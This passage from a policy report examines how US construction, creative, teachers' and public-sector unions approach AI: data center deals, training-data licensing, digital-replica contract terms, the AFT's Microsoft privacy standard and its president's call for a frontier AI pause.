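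These were not typical towns, since a measure tends to reach the ballot where opponents have already organized. The Alliance was also only five weeks old. Still, 40 out of 41 is a lopsided result. Unions can offer a legislator endorsements, volunteers and money, but they have much less to offer a homeowner who expects a higher power bill and doesn't know any electricians. Their influence on data centers is therefore probably greater where legislators decide than where residents vote directly.

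### The case against the deals

Stephen Lerner, a union organizer for about fifty years who worked on the Justice for Janitors campaign, thinks the construction unions are repeating an old mistake. In *It's Time for Labor To Join the Fight Against Data Centers* (2026), republished by Portside, he writes that 80% of US construction workers belonged to unions at the end of the Second World War, most of them under master contracts that applied across many projects, compared with 11% today. The industry has added almost 7 million jobs since the war, while the number of union members has stayed around 1 million.

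Lerner blames part of this on project labor agreements. As unions lost ground, they concentrated their limited membership on the big, well-paid projects these agreements cover, and non-union contractors took over the ordinary work members had left. In the 1970s and 1980s, for example, construction of the Washington subway absorbed union workers while smaller jobs in the area went non-union. When such a boom ends, members return to a market where contractors no longer hire through union halls. Lerner expects the data center boom to have the same effect and wants unions to join the movement against data centers instead.

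The membership figures are sound, and today's 11% matches the official survey. But the Metro can't account for much of the national decline, because unions were losing members in much of the private sector in those decades and many large companies were deliberately switching to non-union builders. Unions also don't have to abandon ordinary work if they recruit fast enough, and a record intake of apprentices suggests that they are trying. The best evidence would come from places like Columbus and northern Virginia. If the union share of work on schools, offices and apartment buildings there falls while data centers take half the hours, Lerner is right about the danger.

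McManus replies that a boycott would achieve nothing. If the union decided data centers were wrong for America, McManus told Levy, "the data centers would still be getting built", and non-union workers would presumably build them. Don Slaiman of IBEW Local 26 has made a more enthusiastic case, calling data centers the "aqueducts of our era" in a *New York Times* article that Lerner criticizes. McManus is probably right that unions couldn't stop the boom by themselves. But union opposition has helped defeat bills in several states, so the unions' choice affects how many data centers get built and on what terms. That choice would matter more if they joined the voters who are already winning local ballots. McManus also doesn't answer Lerner's point about what members will do after the boom.

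### No position on frontier safety rules

In its 2026 announcements about OpenAI, the Michigan site and federal data center standards, NABTU discussed wages, training, permits and energy, but not how AI companies should test their models or report dangerous incidents. Individual unions may have expressed views elsewhere. NABTU's silence is consistent with the prediction that construction unions would accept testing and reporting rules, but it could also mean that their leaders had never thought about the matter, which seems at least as likely.

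Some proposals would force them to think about it. The federal bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, for example, would pause new data center construction nationwide until AI safeguards are in place, and the IBEW campaigns against such moratoriums. Construction unions would find it harder to judge a safety law whose effect on building work is uncertain. If OpenAI told NABTU that such a law would delay its next ten data centers, union leaders would have thousands of members' jobs at stake and little technical knowledge to check the claim. OpenAI could easily raise the subject under the memorandum, which aims for the two to work together on "policy development."

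## Creative unions and the use of their work as training data

Language models learn to write by processing huge amounts of text, including novels, scripts and news reports. Models that make video or music learn similarly from films and recordings. Most of the writers, actors, musicians and journalists who made that material received no payment for its use in training, and they now compete with models that can draft a scene or imitate a voice.

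Creative unions have done much better at limiting AI imitation than at getting money for the use of their members' work as training data, mainly because most members don't own that work.

### Who can sell a license

Under US copyright law, work that an employee creates as part of the job is usually "work made for hire", and the employer owns it from the start. That covers most film and television scripts and nearly everything a staff reporter writes. An actor's performance becomes part of a film that the studio owns. Freelance journalists keep their copyright unless they sign it away. In music, the song and the recording have separate copyrights. A record company often controls the recording, and session musicians usually own neither copyright.

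An AI company that wants to train on a studio's scripts negotiates a license with the studio. The Writers Guild of America (WGA), the union of film and television writers, cannot grant or refuse the license and can only bargain with the studio for a share of the fee.

Hollywood unions could model payment for AI training on residuals, which studios owe when they reuse a film or episode they already own. Under the first-year terms of the Writers Guild of America's 2026 contract, a one-hour episode on one of the largest streaming services earns its writers $89,370 in residuals over three years, according to the WGA's summary. The Guild hasn't won a residual for training.

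Book authors are in a stronger position because they usually keep their copyright and can sue. Their cases are about fair use, which allows some copying without permission, depending partly on its purpose and on whether it damages the market for the original. In June 2025 two federal judges in San Francisco ruled on whether AI training qualifies. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, Judge William Alsup held that training on books was fair use, and so was scanning books that Anthropic had bought, but that building a library from pirated copies was not. Anthropic agreed that September to settle for $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 for each of roughly 500,000 books. In *Kadrey v. Meta*, Judge Vince Chhabria ruled for Meta because the authors had not shown that its models hurt their sales. But he thought that training without permission would be illegal in many other cases, since a model can flood the market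 with competing works.

Under Judge Alsup's reasoning, an AI company needs a lawful copy of a book but not the author's consent, so it could train on a novel for the price of one copy. Under Judge Chhabria's reasoning, authors who could prove harm to their market could insist on a license. Neither ruling binds other judges. The Anthropic settlement paid authors for the piracy of their books, not for training on them.

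In film, news and music, the employer or record company usually files the lawsuit. *The New York Times* sued OpenAI and Microsoft in 2023, and Disney and Universal sued the image generator Midjourney in 2025. Universal Music, which is separate from the film studio, sued the music generator Udio and settled in October 2025 with a plan for a licensed service. The writers' union can only push the copyright owners to act. In September 2026 its magazine reported a call for studios to "come off the sidelines" (Henerson 2026).

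### The Writers Guild's contracts

AI was one of the issues in the Guild's 2023 strike, which lasted 148 days according to the law firm DLA Piper (2023). According to the WGA's (2023) summary of the contract that ended the strike, AI can't write or rewrite scripts and similar work, which the contract calls "literary material", and AI-generated text can't count as source material. The source material rule protects a writer's credit and rights, because a writer who adapts existing material normally gets less of both than one who invents the story.

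According to WGA's *Know Your Rights*, if a studio gives a writer an AI-generated screenplay to rewrite, the writer counts as the first writer and the studio can't pay only a rewrite fee. The studio may still generate as many drafts as it likes, but it saves much less money. The rule protects writers less when a studio needs fewer of them, for example because one writer with a good AI tool can do the work of three.

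Writers may use AI if the company consents, but the company can't make them use it, and it must tell them if material it gives them is AI-generated. The Guild won neither a ban on using its members' work to train AI nor payment for that use. It reserved the right to argue later that such training violates the contract or other law, which at least stopped studios from claiming that the Guild had agreed to it.

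The 2026 contract keeps all of this and adds one clause on training. A studio that licenses scripts to train an AI system must notify the Guild in writing (WGA, 2026). The Guild can then ask for a confidential meeting to discuss the license, "including remuneration, if any". The studio doesn't have to offer any money at that meeting.

The duty to notify is also narrow. It applies only when an unaffiliated company pays for the license and will use the scripts to train a commercial system, open to the public, that creates new outputs. A studio that trains an in-house tool on its old scripts owes no notice. On a plain reading, a studio that shares scripts with a parent company that builds AI models, such as Amazon, owes none either. The clause sets no deadline, so notice could arrive after the studio has signed the deal. The clause also doesn't bind an AI company that copies scripts from the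 web without asking, because that company has no contract with the Guild.

Notice is still useful, because a union can't bargain over a license it doesn't know about. But the contract runs until May 2030, a long time in a field where models change every few months. The Guild focused mostly on its health fund, winning a projected $280 million in new company contributions over the four years.

### SAG-AFTRA's contracts

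SAG-AFTRA represents screen actors and many voice performers, singers and broadcasters. Its 2023 contract, which also followed a strike, focused on digital replicas, meaning computer-made copies of a real person's voice or likeness. The union's bulletin *A.I. Digital Replicas* (2024) explains the types. An "employment-based" replica is made as part of a job, for example when a studio scans an actor on set. A producer can also use an "independently created" replica, such as one the actor made earlier. Background actors have a separate category.

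SAG-AFTRA lists informed consent and pay for replicas, including those of dead performers, among its 2023 gains. Actors can also refuse to let a producer use their name and features to prompt an AI system to make a "synthetic" performer with recognizable features of theirs, such as their eyes or mouth.

The 2026 contract closed several gaps in these rules, which the Association of Talent Agents' *ATA Excerpted Summary 2026 TV/Theatrical Tentative Agreement* (2026) compares with the earlier ones:

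| Subject | 2023 contract | 2026 contract |
|---|---|---|
| Replica made from film footage, without a scan | Unclear whether full protection applied | Same protection as a scanned replica |
| Independently created replica | Consent and benefit contributions, but pay open to negotiation | At least the day performer's rate, plus residuals |
| Dubbing an actor into another language with a replica | No consent needed | Consent needed for productions that start filming from July 2027 |
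| Altering a performance within the script | No new consent needed | Only scripts the actor received by the last day of performing the scene count |
| Using a replica during a strike | No specific ban | Banned where the use needs consent and the actor could refuse to work |
| Fully synthetic performers | Notice to the union and bargaining | Also a commitment to prefer humans, a fixed bargaining schedule and arbitration |
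| Licensing performances to train AI | No duty to notify | Notice and a meeting on request, much as in the writers' contract |

The pay floor for independent replicas makes them more expensive, so studios have less reason to use them. A replica may still be cheaper than hiring the actor if one day's pay covers footage that would have taken the actor a week.

Synthetic performers are harder to regulate because no one's consent is required. The best-known example is Tilly Norwood, an AI-generated actress. Studios stated in the 2026 contract that they don't intend to put a synthetic performer in a human role unless it brings "significant additional value" to the film, even compared with a replica of a real actor. According to TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA's New AI Protections*, producers bear the burden of proof. But "value" is a subjective standard, and much will depend on how the first arbitrators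 apply it. The union can seek damages above what a human actor would have earned, so breaking the rule could cost a studio more than following it.

Members approved the deal with 91.4% in favor, Screen Daily reported. Turnout was only 19.25%, according to Molly Se-kyung, so fewer than one in five eligible members voted yes. In 2023, about 78% voted yes on a turnout of about 38%. The share of all eligible members who voted no therefore fell from roughly 8% to under 2%, which is better evidence of falling opposition than the 91.4% approval rate. Some actors still consider anything short of an outright ban on AI and synthetic performers a failure by their union, according to an article summarized in Feedbagel's *SAG-AFTRA's AI Deal Closes Key Loopholes in Hollywood Actor Protections*.

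SAG-AFTRA has adapted the rules to other kinds of work. The live-action rules cover a synthetic performer only if it looks human, which would exclude a character such as a talking dog. For television animation, the union therefore got producers to give notice and bargain over any synthetic voice, whether or not the character is human (SAG-AFTRA, 2025). Producers of commercials must generally give 48 hours' notice before a job that involves making or using a replica, according to DLA Piper (2025).

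SAG-AFTRA has come closest to treating AI as a market, where actors rent out digital copies of themselves at a minimum price. The Writers Guild has come closer to a ban, at least on AI as a credited writer. The difference probably comes more from the work than from ideology. A replica of a famous face is valuable because of whose face it is, but a studio doesn't need to rent a particular writer's style if a general model can produce a passable script. On training, though, the two unions have nearly identical clauses. The NewsGuild, the journalists' union, and the Writers Guild have between them won oversight of AI tools and notice of training licenses, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump’s AI Plan Leaves Labor Groups Wanting More Tech Guardrails* (2026).

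### The NO FAKES Act

A union contract can't stop a stranger from putting an actor's face in a fake advertisement. SAG-AFTRA has dealt directly with some companies, and Mills Rodrigo reports that the union reached a deal with OpenAI's video app Sora to crack down on videos that used actors' likenesses. A federal law would cover people and companies that have no agreement with the union.

The NO FAKES Act would give every person a property right in their voice and visual likeness. Anyone who made or distributed an unauthorized digital replica could be liable, and so could a platform that knowingly hosted one. A person could ask a platform to remove a replica without suing first, according to Donaldson (2026), *Senate Committee Advances Bill to Protect Name, Image, Likeness and Voice*. If the user who posted it objected, the platform would restore it unless the person who requested the removal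 sued within 14 days. News reporting, parody and criticism would be exempt. Licenses would have to be in writing, describe the intended uses and last no more than 10 years during the person's life, according to the Free Speech Coalition's *NO FAKES Act of 2026 (US S.4591)*. The 10-year limit would help young actors who might otherwise sign away the rights to their likeness permanently.

The Senate Judiciary Committee approved the bill unanimously on June 18, 2026. More than 16,000 SAG-AFTRA members had signed a letter supporting it, and the office of Rep. Salazar, its main House sponsor, lists the AFL-CIO, OpenAI, YouTube and Disney among its backers. OpenAI's support makes sense because the bill regulates copies of people and does not make anyone pay for training data, so backing it costs an AI developer fairly little.

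Digital rights groups oppose the bill. Writing for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, Trendacosta (2026) argues in *Tell Congress* that it would add another layer of internet censorship instead of targeting the real privacy harms. The worry is reasonable, because a platform facing liability has an incentive to remove a doubtful video before checking it, though the process for objecting would help somewhat. Some senators on the committee also had free speech concerns. On September 30, Republican Senator Ted Cruz single-handedly blocked the bill on the Senate floor when its Republican sponsor, Marsha Blackburn, tried to advance it, according to Raw Story's *Ted Cruz torpedoes fellow Republican's signature bill on the Senate floor* (2026).

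### Does license income give creators a stake in AI's growth?

Training licenses could bring writers money, but the 2026 contracts don't guarantee any. The new health contributions average $70 million a year. If studios passed on a tenth of their license fees to writers, they would have to sell $700 million worth of licenses every year to match that amount.

The form of payment matters as much as the amount. Writers would share construction workers' interest in AI's growth only if their payments rose with use of the model, or if AI companies kept licensing new scripts. A lump sum for existing scripts gives them no stake in the model's success. It would also go mostly to people with many past credits, while new writers would face most of the competition from AI. License income could therefore divide a union by age.

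The Anthropic settlement gives a rough idea of what training data is worth to a writer. It pays $3,000 per book, which authors often share with a publisher. The minimum fee for writing a one-hour network episode was $46,759 before the 2026 contract, so a writer who lost one such assignment to AI would need more than fifteen settlement payments to make up for it. For most members, then, protecting paid work is likely to matter far more than selling training data, and the unions' bargaining is consistent with that.

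The demand for consent doesn't slow frontier AI much either. Consent to replicas restricts what studios do with finished models, and OpenAI can train a larger model without copying anyone's face. Consent to training could slow developers considerably if courts required it, because they would have to find and pay a huge number of owners. But Alsup's ruling would mostly remove that requirement if other courts followed it. Anthropic raised $13 billion the same month it agreed to pay authors $1.5 billion. A company of that size can treat copyright payments as an ordinary expense, and strict licensing rules might mainly hurt smaller competitors.

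### Where these demands meet frontier safety rules

Creative unions and safety regulators both have reasons to want AI companies to disclose their training data. A union can't claim payment without knowing that a company used its members' work, and a regulator may want to know whether a model was trained on dangerous laboratory methods. The European Union's AI Act addresses both interests. Developers of general-purpose models must publish a summary of their training content and follow a copyright policy, and developers of the most capable models must also assess serious risks and report serious incidents. But even if a screenwriter can learn from a summary whether the data includes a studio's library, a biosecurity expert may learn nothing useful from it.

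Provenance rules, which require labels or hidden marks on AI-generated content, can help actors find fake performances and help the public spot impersonation and fraud. They do little to prevent the large-scale harms that most frontier safety rules address.

The remaining frontier safety rules have almost no connection to creators' jobs. A model could be dangerous or harmless whether it learned from licensed scripts or pirated novels. Creative unions may support testing and incident reporting anyway, as SAG-AFTRA did when it backed SB 1047, California's failed frontier safety bill of 2024, but their members' contracts and income don't depend on those rules.

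In its AI framework of March 2026, the White House asked Congress to pass a federal law on digital replicas, which performers want, and to override state AI regulations. Union leaders criticized the second request, Bloomberg Government reported. If both ended up in one bill, SAG-AFTRA would have to choose between a protection its members have sought for years and state safety laws that few of them would notice losing. The NO FAKES Act poses a much smaller version of this problem, since it would override only state laws on digital replicas and would spare those in force by January 2, 2025, such as Tennessee's ELVIS Act.

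## Teachers' unions: from partnership with AI companies to a call for a pause

On December 1, 2026, Randi Weingarten, the president of the American Federation of Teachers (AFT), called for a pause on dangerous frontier AI systems. Seventeen months earlier, the union had agreed to take $23 million from Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic to teach its members to use AI. The AFT represents schoolteachers, nurses, college staff and government employees. AI companies pay for some of the members' training and sell tools to some of their employers.

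### The training academy

The AFT announced its National Academy for AI Instruction on July 8, 2025, with its New York City local, the United Federation of Teachers (UFT), as host. Microsoft pledged $12.5 million and OpenAI $10 million over five years, and Anthropic gave $500,000 for the first year, according to *American Federation of Teachers (AFT) Partnerships with Ed Tech Companies, 2022-25* (2025), a critical history on a campus labor blog. OpenAI is giving $8 million of its share in cash and the rest in engineering help, computing and advice. The academy aims to train 400,000 educators, about a tenth of the country's teachers.

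According to The Independent, teachers, not the funders, design and lead the courses, and the union owns the materials. The newspaper also reports that the courses include tools from several companies. The idea came from the head of Bloomberg Beta, a venture capital fund, who had studied the building trades' training centers. But contractors who want to hire the graduates help pay for those centers, while the academy's money comes from companies that want teachers to use their products.

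In September 2025 two UFT chapter leaders complained that the academy had started with little input from ordinary members. One of them, Kyle DeAngelis, handed Weingarten their complaint, *An Open Letter to AFT President Randi Weingarten* (DeAngelis, 2025), with a copy of *Empire of AI*, Karen Hao's critical book about OpenAI. The timing supports the complaint, since the AFT's executive council endorsed the academy two weeks after its public launch, in *On the Formation of a National Academy for AI Instruction*. Convention delegates had voted in 2024 to engage with technology developers, but their resolution did not mention taking the developers' money.

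In the AFT's *National Academy for AI Instruction FAQs* (2025), the union's leaders replied that the partnership was a matter of "strategic necessity, not blind trust". They argued that AI was coming into schools anyway, that the federal government did not want the union's opinion, and that teachers who stayed away would have no influence over how schools used AI.

### The ten-point plan

By the following spring, Weingarten wanted much less AI in classrooms. In a speech on May 27, 2026, she called for a ban on screens through second grade, with exceptions such as support for disabled students. She also wanted elementary schools to end student-facing AI, such as digital tutors. For anyone under 16, she wanted to ban "social companion" chatbots, which simulate human relationships.

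The other points, listed in the AFT's *'Devices Down, Eyes Up, Hands-On'*, include a privacy and safety standard for school AI, research that the technology industry does not pay for, and a tax on large technology companies. Several are older union goals, such as more school funding and more hands-on learning. Weingarten said she was not asking for a total ban on AI. None of the ten points concerns how companies train or test frontier models.

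In July the AFT's convention adopted most of this as union policy. More than 3,000 delegates attended, according to the AFT. Their resolution, *Preparing for the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, goes further on jobs and the environment than the speech did. It supports a legal right to bargain over how employers choose and use AI, and a right to refuse unsafe or untested systems that an employer adopts without consulting workers. It also demands binding limits on data centers' emissions and their use of energy and water, but not a moratorium on building them.

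### What teachers want from AI rules

Privacy is hard to protect because AI can connect details that seem harmless separately. Sparks (2026), in *Microsoft Agrees to New Student Privacy Protections for AI*, gives an example. One teacher uploads notes on her reading lessons for students with dyslexia. A student's essay, which shows signs of dyslexia, describes a family fight on vacation in Maine. Another teacher asks an AI tool for help with a kind letter to a child whose parents decided to divorce after a trip to Maine. With all three documents, the tool could identify the child and learn about both the disability and the divorce.

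Teachers also worry about children's attachment to chatbots. The convention resolution blames companion chatbots and similar systems for interfering with children's relationships, persistence and emotional growth. A chatbot that kept children's data private could still do this harm, so the AFT wants age limits as well as data rules.

Teachers also want to keep making the decisions about their students. The union in St. Paul, Minnesota, recently added language about AI to its contract. Its president, Leah Van Dassor, welcomes tools that make the job faster "but only as long as people are still making the deep decisions", as Sparks (2026) reported in *Teachers’ Union’s AI Plan Seeks ‘Big Tech Tax,’ Elementary Screen Bans*.

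Jobs are another concern. After watching AI grade classwork instantly, a high school English teacher asked, "Are we going to be replaced with AI?" (Fortune, 2025). Weingarten has been fairly confident that classroom teachers won't be. In January 2024 she said that technology companies had tried to replace them about twenty years earlier and failed. Teaching assistants have more reason to worry. Sal Khan, the founder of Khan Academy, explained its AI assistant by asking people to imagine four or five graduate students helping in every classroom. The AFT represents thousands of graduate students who do similar work at universities.

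These demands are mostly for workplace AI rules, plus protections for children. School districts and state legislatures could meet all of them without changing how OpenAI trains its next model.

### The standard that Microsoft signed

On September 9, 2026, the AFT, the UFT and Microsoft announced a contract based on the privacy standard Weingarten had asked for in May. Microsoft and the academy are the parties. The National Academy for AI Instruction's *AI Safety & Privacy Standard for Schools* (2026) has ten principles, and a company that signs has to comply with all of them. These are some of the duties most relevant to teachers' concerns:

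| Subject | What Microsoft must do | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Training AI models | Keep students' and teachers' prompts, files and results out of model training, including data it already holds | Safety filters may use the data, and usage data stripped of identities may help improve products |
| Tracking | Collect no biometric data, log no keystrokes and build no long-term profiles | A district can approve exceptions in writing, and two public-speaking tools are exempt |
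| Companion chatbots | Offer no features designed to simulate friendship or create emotional dependence | A child may still become attached to a tool that nobody designed for it |
| AI agents | Switch off, by default, agents that act for students outside Microsoft's own systems | A district administrator can switch them on |
| Data breaches | Tell the district within 72 hours of learning of a breach | Microsoft's first notice may be incomplete |

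The contract covers only generative AI products that Microsoft designs and markets mainly for education. It excludes general office, communication and cloud products, even when schools buy them. The World Socialist Web Site's *AFT President Weingarten’s AI “safety standard” is a corporatist pact with Microsoft* (2026) argues that this leaves out Microsoft 365, Copilot, Teams and Azure, which schools use every day. The site is generally hostile to union leaders, but its objection is mostly right, because ordinary Teams and Word are plainly not education products under that definition. The contract doesn't name the excluded products, so it is unclear whether school versions of Copilot are covered.

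School districts also have to act, because under the contract they can enforce the protections only after adding them to their own agreements with Microsoft. Microsoft's *AI Safety and Privacy Standard Fact Sheet* also describes schools adding them. Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, told Fortune (2026) that the protections would apply to every district on November 1, whether or not it did anything. Microsoft may follow them in a small district that never asks, but that district won't gain a new right to sue.

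### Certification and breaches

Outside auditors certify parts of Microsoft's business against general industry standards, such as SOC 2 for security controls, ISO 27701 for privacy management and ISO 42001 for AI management. Microsoft doesn't yet have ISO 42001 certification for its education products. It hopes to get it by December 31, 2027, nearly sixteen months into a two-year agreement.

These certificates don't show that Microsoft is keeping all ten promises. The most important promise is not to train models on school data outside the safety exception. If the academy asks, a senior Microsoft officer must sign a yearly statement confirming that the company has kept it. Microsoft must also keep records of how it uses the exception, and the academy can ask to review them. This is better than an unsigned policy on a website, but the academy still relies largely on Microsoft's own account.

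If Microsoft breaks a promise that a district has put in its contract, the district can seek damages, and it can end the contract if Microsoft doesn't fix a serious breach. The academy's main penalty, removing Microsoft from the standard, is milder. The academy must first give Microsoft a reasonable time to fix the problem and discuss any disagreement with senior managers. If that fails, the academy or the AFT can remove the company and announce the removal, usually after giving it five business days to comment. They can go to court immediately to stop serious continuing harm, such as forbidden training on student data. The contract has no schedule of fines. Microsoft can also leave with 60 days' notice, but the bans on selling school data or training on it are permanent.

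The AFT called the agreement "iron-clad", which is too strong. Josh Golin, of the children's advocacy group Fairplay, criticized it for putting an unfair burden on schools. According to Common Dreams, he wants laws that state attorneys general and individuals can enforce. Weingarten also wants legislation. The contract gives schools something to use until legislators act, and its ban on training is much more specific than the usual promise of responsible AI.

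Microsoft was the only company to sign at launch, as K-12 Dive reported, and no other company appears to have signed by early December. Weingarten said in September that the union was still negotiating with Anthropic and OpenAI. In May she said the companies were slow to sign because they would have to change their products. Anthropic promised in July to align its Claude for Teachers program with the union's standards. In August it warned that teachers who uploaded student work without their district's approval might still break federal privacy law.

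### From classroom safety to control of AI

Weingarten worried about losing control of AI before the academy existed. At a labor technology conference in January 2024, she warned that if people did not learn to master these tools, "human beings will not run the world, but machines will". Her proposals at the time mostly aimed to give workers a say in how AI is designed.

On September 15, 2026, the AFT's president appeared at the Pro-Human Assembly, a gathering in Washington of AI critics from the left and right. Five days later, the AFT published her column *AI safety must be the priority* (2026), which urged officials to make safety as important as innovation. She wrote that warnings that rogue AI agents could dominate or even wipe out humanity are "no longer the stuff of science fiction", as quoted in VitalLaw's *AFT president says ‘AI safety must be the priority’*.

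The December statement, Weingarten (2026), *We Must Keep Humans in Control*, contains two demands. The first is an immediate pause on developing and deploying frontier systems that "pose potentially catastrophic or existential risks", lasting until safeguards are "meaningful, enforceable and independently verified". The second is a ban, with no stated end, on recursive self-improvement, which she defines as AI systems independently modifying and improving themselves in ways that could escape human oversight.

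Because the pause covers development, a company could not keep training a dangerous model in private. The pause would not affect the tools that teachers use now, unless one ran on a model that regulators judged dangerous. Weingarten's wording leaves open who would make that judgment, who would verify the safeguards, and whether the pause would be national or worldwide. Depending on how broadly regulators read "potentially catastrophic," they could stop every leading company's next model or none of them.

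The word "independently" in the ban creates a similar problem. Fortune (2026) reported in June that Anthropic's engineers were shipping about eight times as much code per quarter in 2026 as before 2025. Engineers who use AI to write the code for its successor are still directing the work. A company could comply with the ban by keeping a person in the process who approves nearly everything, so a workable law would have to define how much human direction is enough.

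In June, Anthropic, one of the academy's funders, backed a pause, but only if several well-resourced companies in several countries agreed to stop on the same terms. Weingarten did not make that a condition, and said competition between nations or companies was no excuse for failing to protect the public. One government could start her version more easily, but it would be harder to defend to people who fear that Chinese developers would continue.

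### The president's call and the union's policy

Weingarten called for the pause in her own name as president, writing "I am calling" for it. The July resolution contains neither a pause nor a ban on recursive self-improvement, but her call fits the policy delegates voted for, which includes democratic oversight and strong regulation of how companies develop AI. As the elected president she can speak for the union, and members gave her another two-year term in July. The AFT's convention meets every two years, so delegates would not normally vote on a pause until 2028. The executive council could adopt it much sooner, as it did with the academy.

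Weingarten has gone well beyond the mild support for frontier safety rules expected from a teachers' union, and her argument is mainly about what could happen to everyone. The statement also mentions workers' economic security and the danger that an AI investment bubble poses to members' pensions, which the AFT had raised with the Treasury in September, but neither explains the call for a ban on recursive self-improvement. Her own convictions are probably the main reason for it. It is less clear how much those convictions matter to members, and the next evidence will be whether the AFT backs the pause with lobbyists, money or endorsements.

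### The NEA and the university professors

The larger National Education Association (NEA) made its AI policy more slowly and involved more members. A task force wrote a draft and held an open hearing in June 2024, and the board then changed the text in response, according to the NEA's *Proposed Policy Statement on the Use of Artificial Intelligence in Education* (2024). On July 4, nearly 7,000 delegates met and approved it, the NEA (2024) announced. The policy is about AI in schools, as Schultz (2024) reported in *NEA Approves AI Guidance, But It's Vital for Educators to Tread Carefully*. This process makes it harder for an NEA president to surprise members with a policy, but it also slows the union's response to a new danger.

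The NEA has also taken money from a technology company, though far less than the AFT. Microsoft gave it $325,000 for AI training, about one-seventieth of the academy's budget, on terms similar to the AFT's. Both unions also signed a school technology group's letter to senators, which distinguished carefully supervised technology in schools from unsupervised entertainment at home. *An Uncomfortable Union* criticizes the unions for signing, arguing that the group wanted to deflect blame for harm that school products cause.

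The American Association of University Professors (AAUP) affiliated with the AFT in 2022 and has concentrated on who makes decisions at universities. In 2025 its committee on AI reported that administrators usually led the adoption of AI with little advice from faculty, and recommended more faculty oversight and a chance to opt out. Professors traditionally help govern their institutions, so they can make these demands through faculty senates as well as contracts. Schoolteachers rely more on bargaining and school boards.

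### Did the companies' money change the union?

The case that it did starts with what the union gave the companies. Besides the academy, the AFT has let Microsoft and Khan Academy post directly on its lesson-sharing website. Truthdig's *Randi Weingarten’s AI Betrayal* calls the academy a Trojan horse that lets the companies lock in long-term influence over schools. The critical history on the labor blog adds that the AFT didn't need the money. The academy's average of $4.6 million a year equals about 2% of the $220 million in dues the union collected in the year to July 2024. In its July resolution, the union demands research free from industry funding, but also promotes the industry-funded academy as a trusted source of training and research.

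But the AFT became more critical after the academy opened. In a 2024 resolution reprinted by Picciano, its delegates called for responsible development of AI and equal access to it. Education Week (2024) also noted its demands for transparency and corporate responsibility. Two years later, the union wanted to keep AI out of elementary students' hands and tax the companies, and its president wanted them to halt their most dangerous work. The 2024 resolution is an imperfect baseline, because Microsoft was already supporting some of the union's work that summer. Even so, if a company paid $10 million to soften the AFT's position on AI, the later demands suggest that it didn't work.

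The money may have had a narrower effect. The AFT's toughest classroom limits apply to tools for students, while the academy trains teachers to use AI themselves, and the companies' market among teachers has remained largely open. A union without company funding might have drawn the same line, since many teachers like having help with lesson plans, so the AFT's record alone is not enough to tell whether the money made a difference.

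Union leaders can point to the Microsoft contract as a benefit of working with the companies. Weingarten said in May that the companies had kept their promise not to influence the academy's courses, and Microsoft, the largest funder, then signed terms that the union could not have imposed. The relationship probably helped, but Microsoft describes the commitments as principles it has long championed, so signing may have required it to change little. The other two funders have not signed, which suggests that partnership gives the union limited leverage when a company would have to change its products.

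The partnership explains much less about the union's call for a pause. Weingarten was already talking about machines running the world eighteen months before the academy opened, and her December statement relies on public warnings from scientists and people inside AI companies. Knowing how a school chatbot stores essays doesn't help a union judge whether a frontier model can escape its developer's control. If the companies' money becomes a problem, members could force a change, as they did with the Gates Foundation. The AFT accepted more than $7.3 million from the foundation between 2009 and 2014, then ended the arrangement after members made their distrust clear.

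## Public-sector unions and AI in government

Caseworkers who decide food-aid eligibility and clerks who enter court records have more reason than most teachers to fear losing their jobs to software. Many belong to the American Federation of State, County and Municipal Employees (AFSCME) or the Service Employees International Union (SEIU). The largest union for federal workers is the American Federation of Government Employees (AFGE). Public-sector unions have won some of the strictest limits on AI in any American workplace, but those limits apply to government agencies and hardly at all to the companies that build the models.

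### What changes when the employer is a government

The federal law that makes private employers bargain doesn't cover governments. States write the rules for their own public employees, and some leave little room to bargain over AI. Washington State forbids agencies covered by its main bargaining statute to negotiate over their use of technology, according to the Washington State Legislature. Many states, including New York, also ban strikes by public employees.

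But public employees can help choose their employer. Caseworkers can campaign for a governor, who then negotiates their contract and signs or vetoes bills on the same subjects. A union that can't win a rule in bargaining can therefore ask the legislature for it.

Tight budgets give agencies a reason to replace staff with AI. In 2026 AFSCME blamed the 2025 federal tax and spending law, H.R. 1, for state and local shortfalls, and accused officials of using AI as an excuse to cut jobs. These cuts are often hard to see, and a union has trouble fighting a job loss when nobody has been fired. In *Intro to Bargaining Over AI*, a training presentation for AFSCME staff, Ho (2025) described a trend toward AI that assists workers, but noted that employers were already using AI to avoid filling vacancies.

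The people an agency serves are voters too. If software wrongly denies food aid to a thousand households, legislators will hear about it, and the union gains allies. But voters also pay taxes, and some would rather get an answer from software in a minute than wait a month for a caseworker.

### What AFSCME and the Service Employees want

AFSCME's convention in Chicago in August 2026 approved resolutions on AI at work and on data centers (AFSCME, 2026). Resolution 77, *Artificial Intelligence in the Workplace* (AFSCME, 2026), commits the union to making AI a mandatory subject of bargaining, meaning that an employer must negotiate over it if the union asks. Public employers often reply that technology is a management right. AFSCME also opposes letting AI make "rights-determining decisions", such as who gets benefits, and wants taxes on the AI industry to pay for retraining.

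AFSCME's Resolution 23, *Data Centers* (2026), opposes state and local subsidies for data centers. If a subsidy is unavoidable, AFSCME wants governments to disclose and assess it, with as few secrecy agreements as the law allows. It wants residents to have a say in whether and how companies build, and it wants local governments to keep their control rather than lose it to the state. It also wants developers to report expected power and water use before approval, hire locally, pay prevailing wages and use registered apprentices.

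The resolution's most contentious line tells AFSCME and its affiliates to "consider supporting" state and local moratoriums "as appropriate", to allow time to study the effects. That is much weaker than an endorsement. Locals in Pennsylvania and Oregon submitted the resolution, while AFSCME's executive board co-sponsored Resolution 77, so local activists may be more interested in moratoriums than national leaders are.

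Members' jobs explain much of this position. A tax break for a data center reduces the budget that pays public employees, unless the center brings in enough other revenue to offset it. AFSCME says data centers don't bring in enough, but that depends on whether the company would have built there without the tax break. The building trades defend such tax breaks in Virginia and also disagree with AFSCME over a federal permitting bill. The two sides agree on wages and apprenticeships, which gives them a basis for a deal.

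The Service Employees International Union (SEIU) has mostly worked through state contracts. Oregon's *AI in the Workplace* (2025) proposed reopening the state's contract with SEIU Local 503 for 60 days of bargaining over AI. In California, Governor Newsom ordered agencies to prepare support, such as better severance pay, for workers who lose their jobs to AI. SEIU Local 1000, which represents state workers, responded in its *Statement on New AI Executive Order* that workers can't be an afterthought, and that AI tools were already creating extra work and inaccurate results.

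### New York's limits on AI in public jobs

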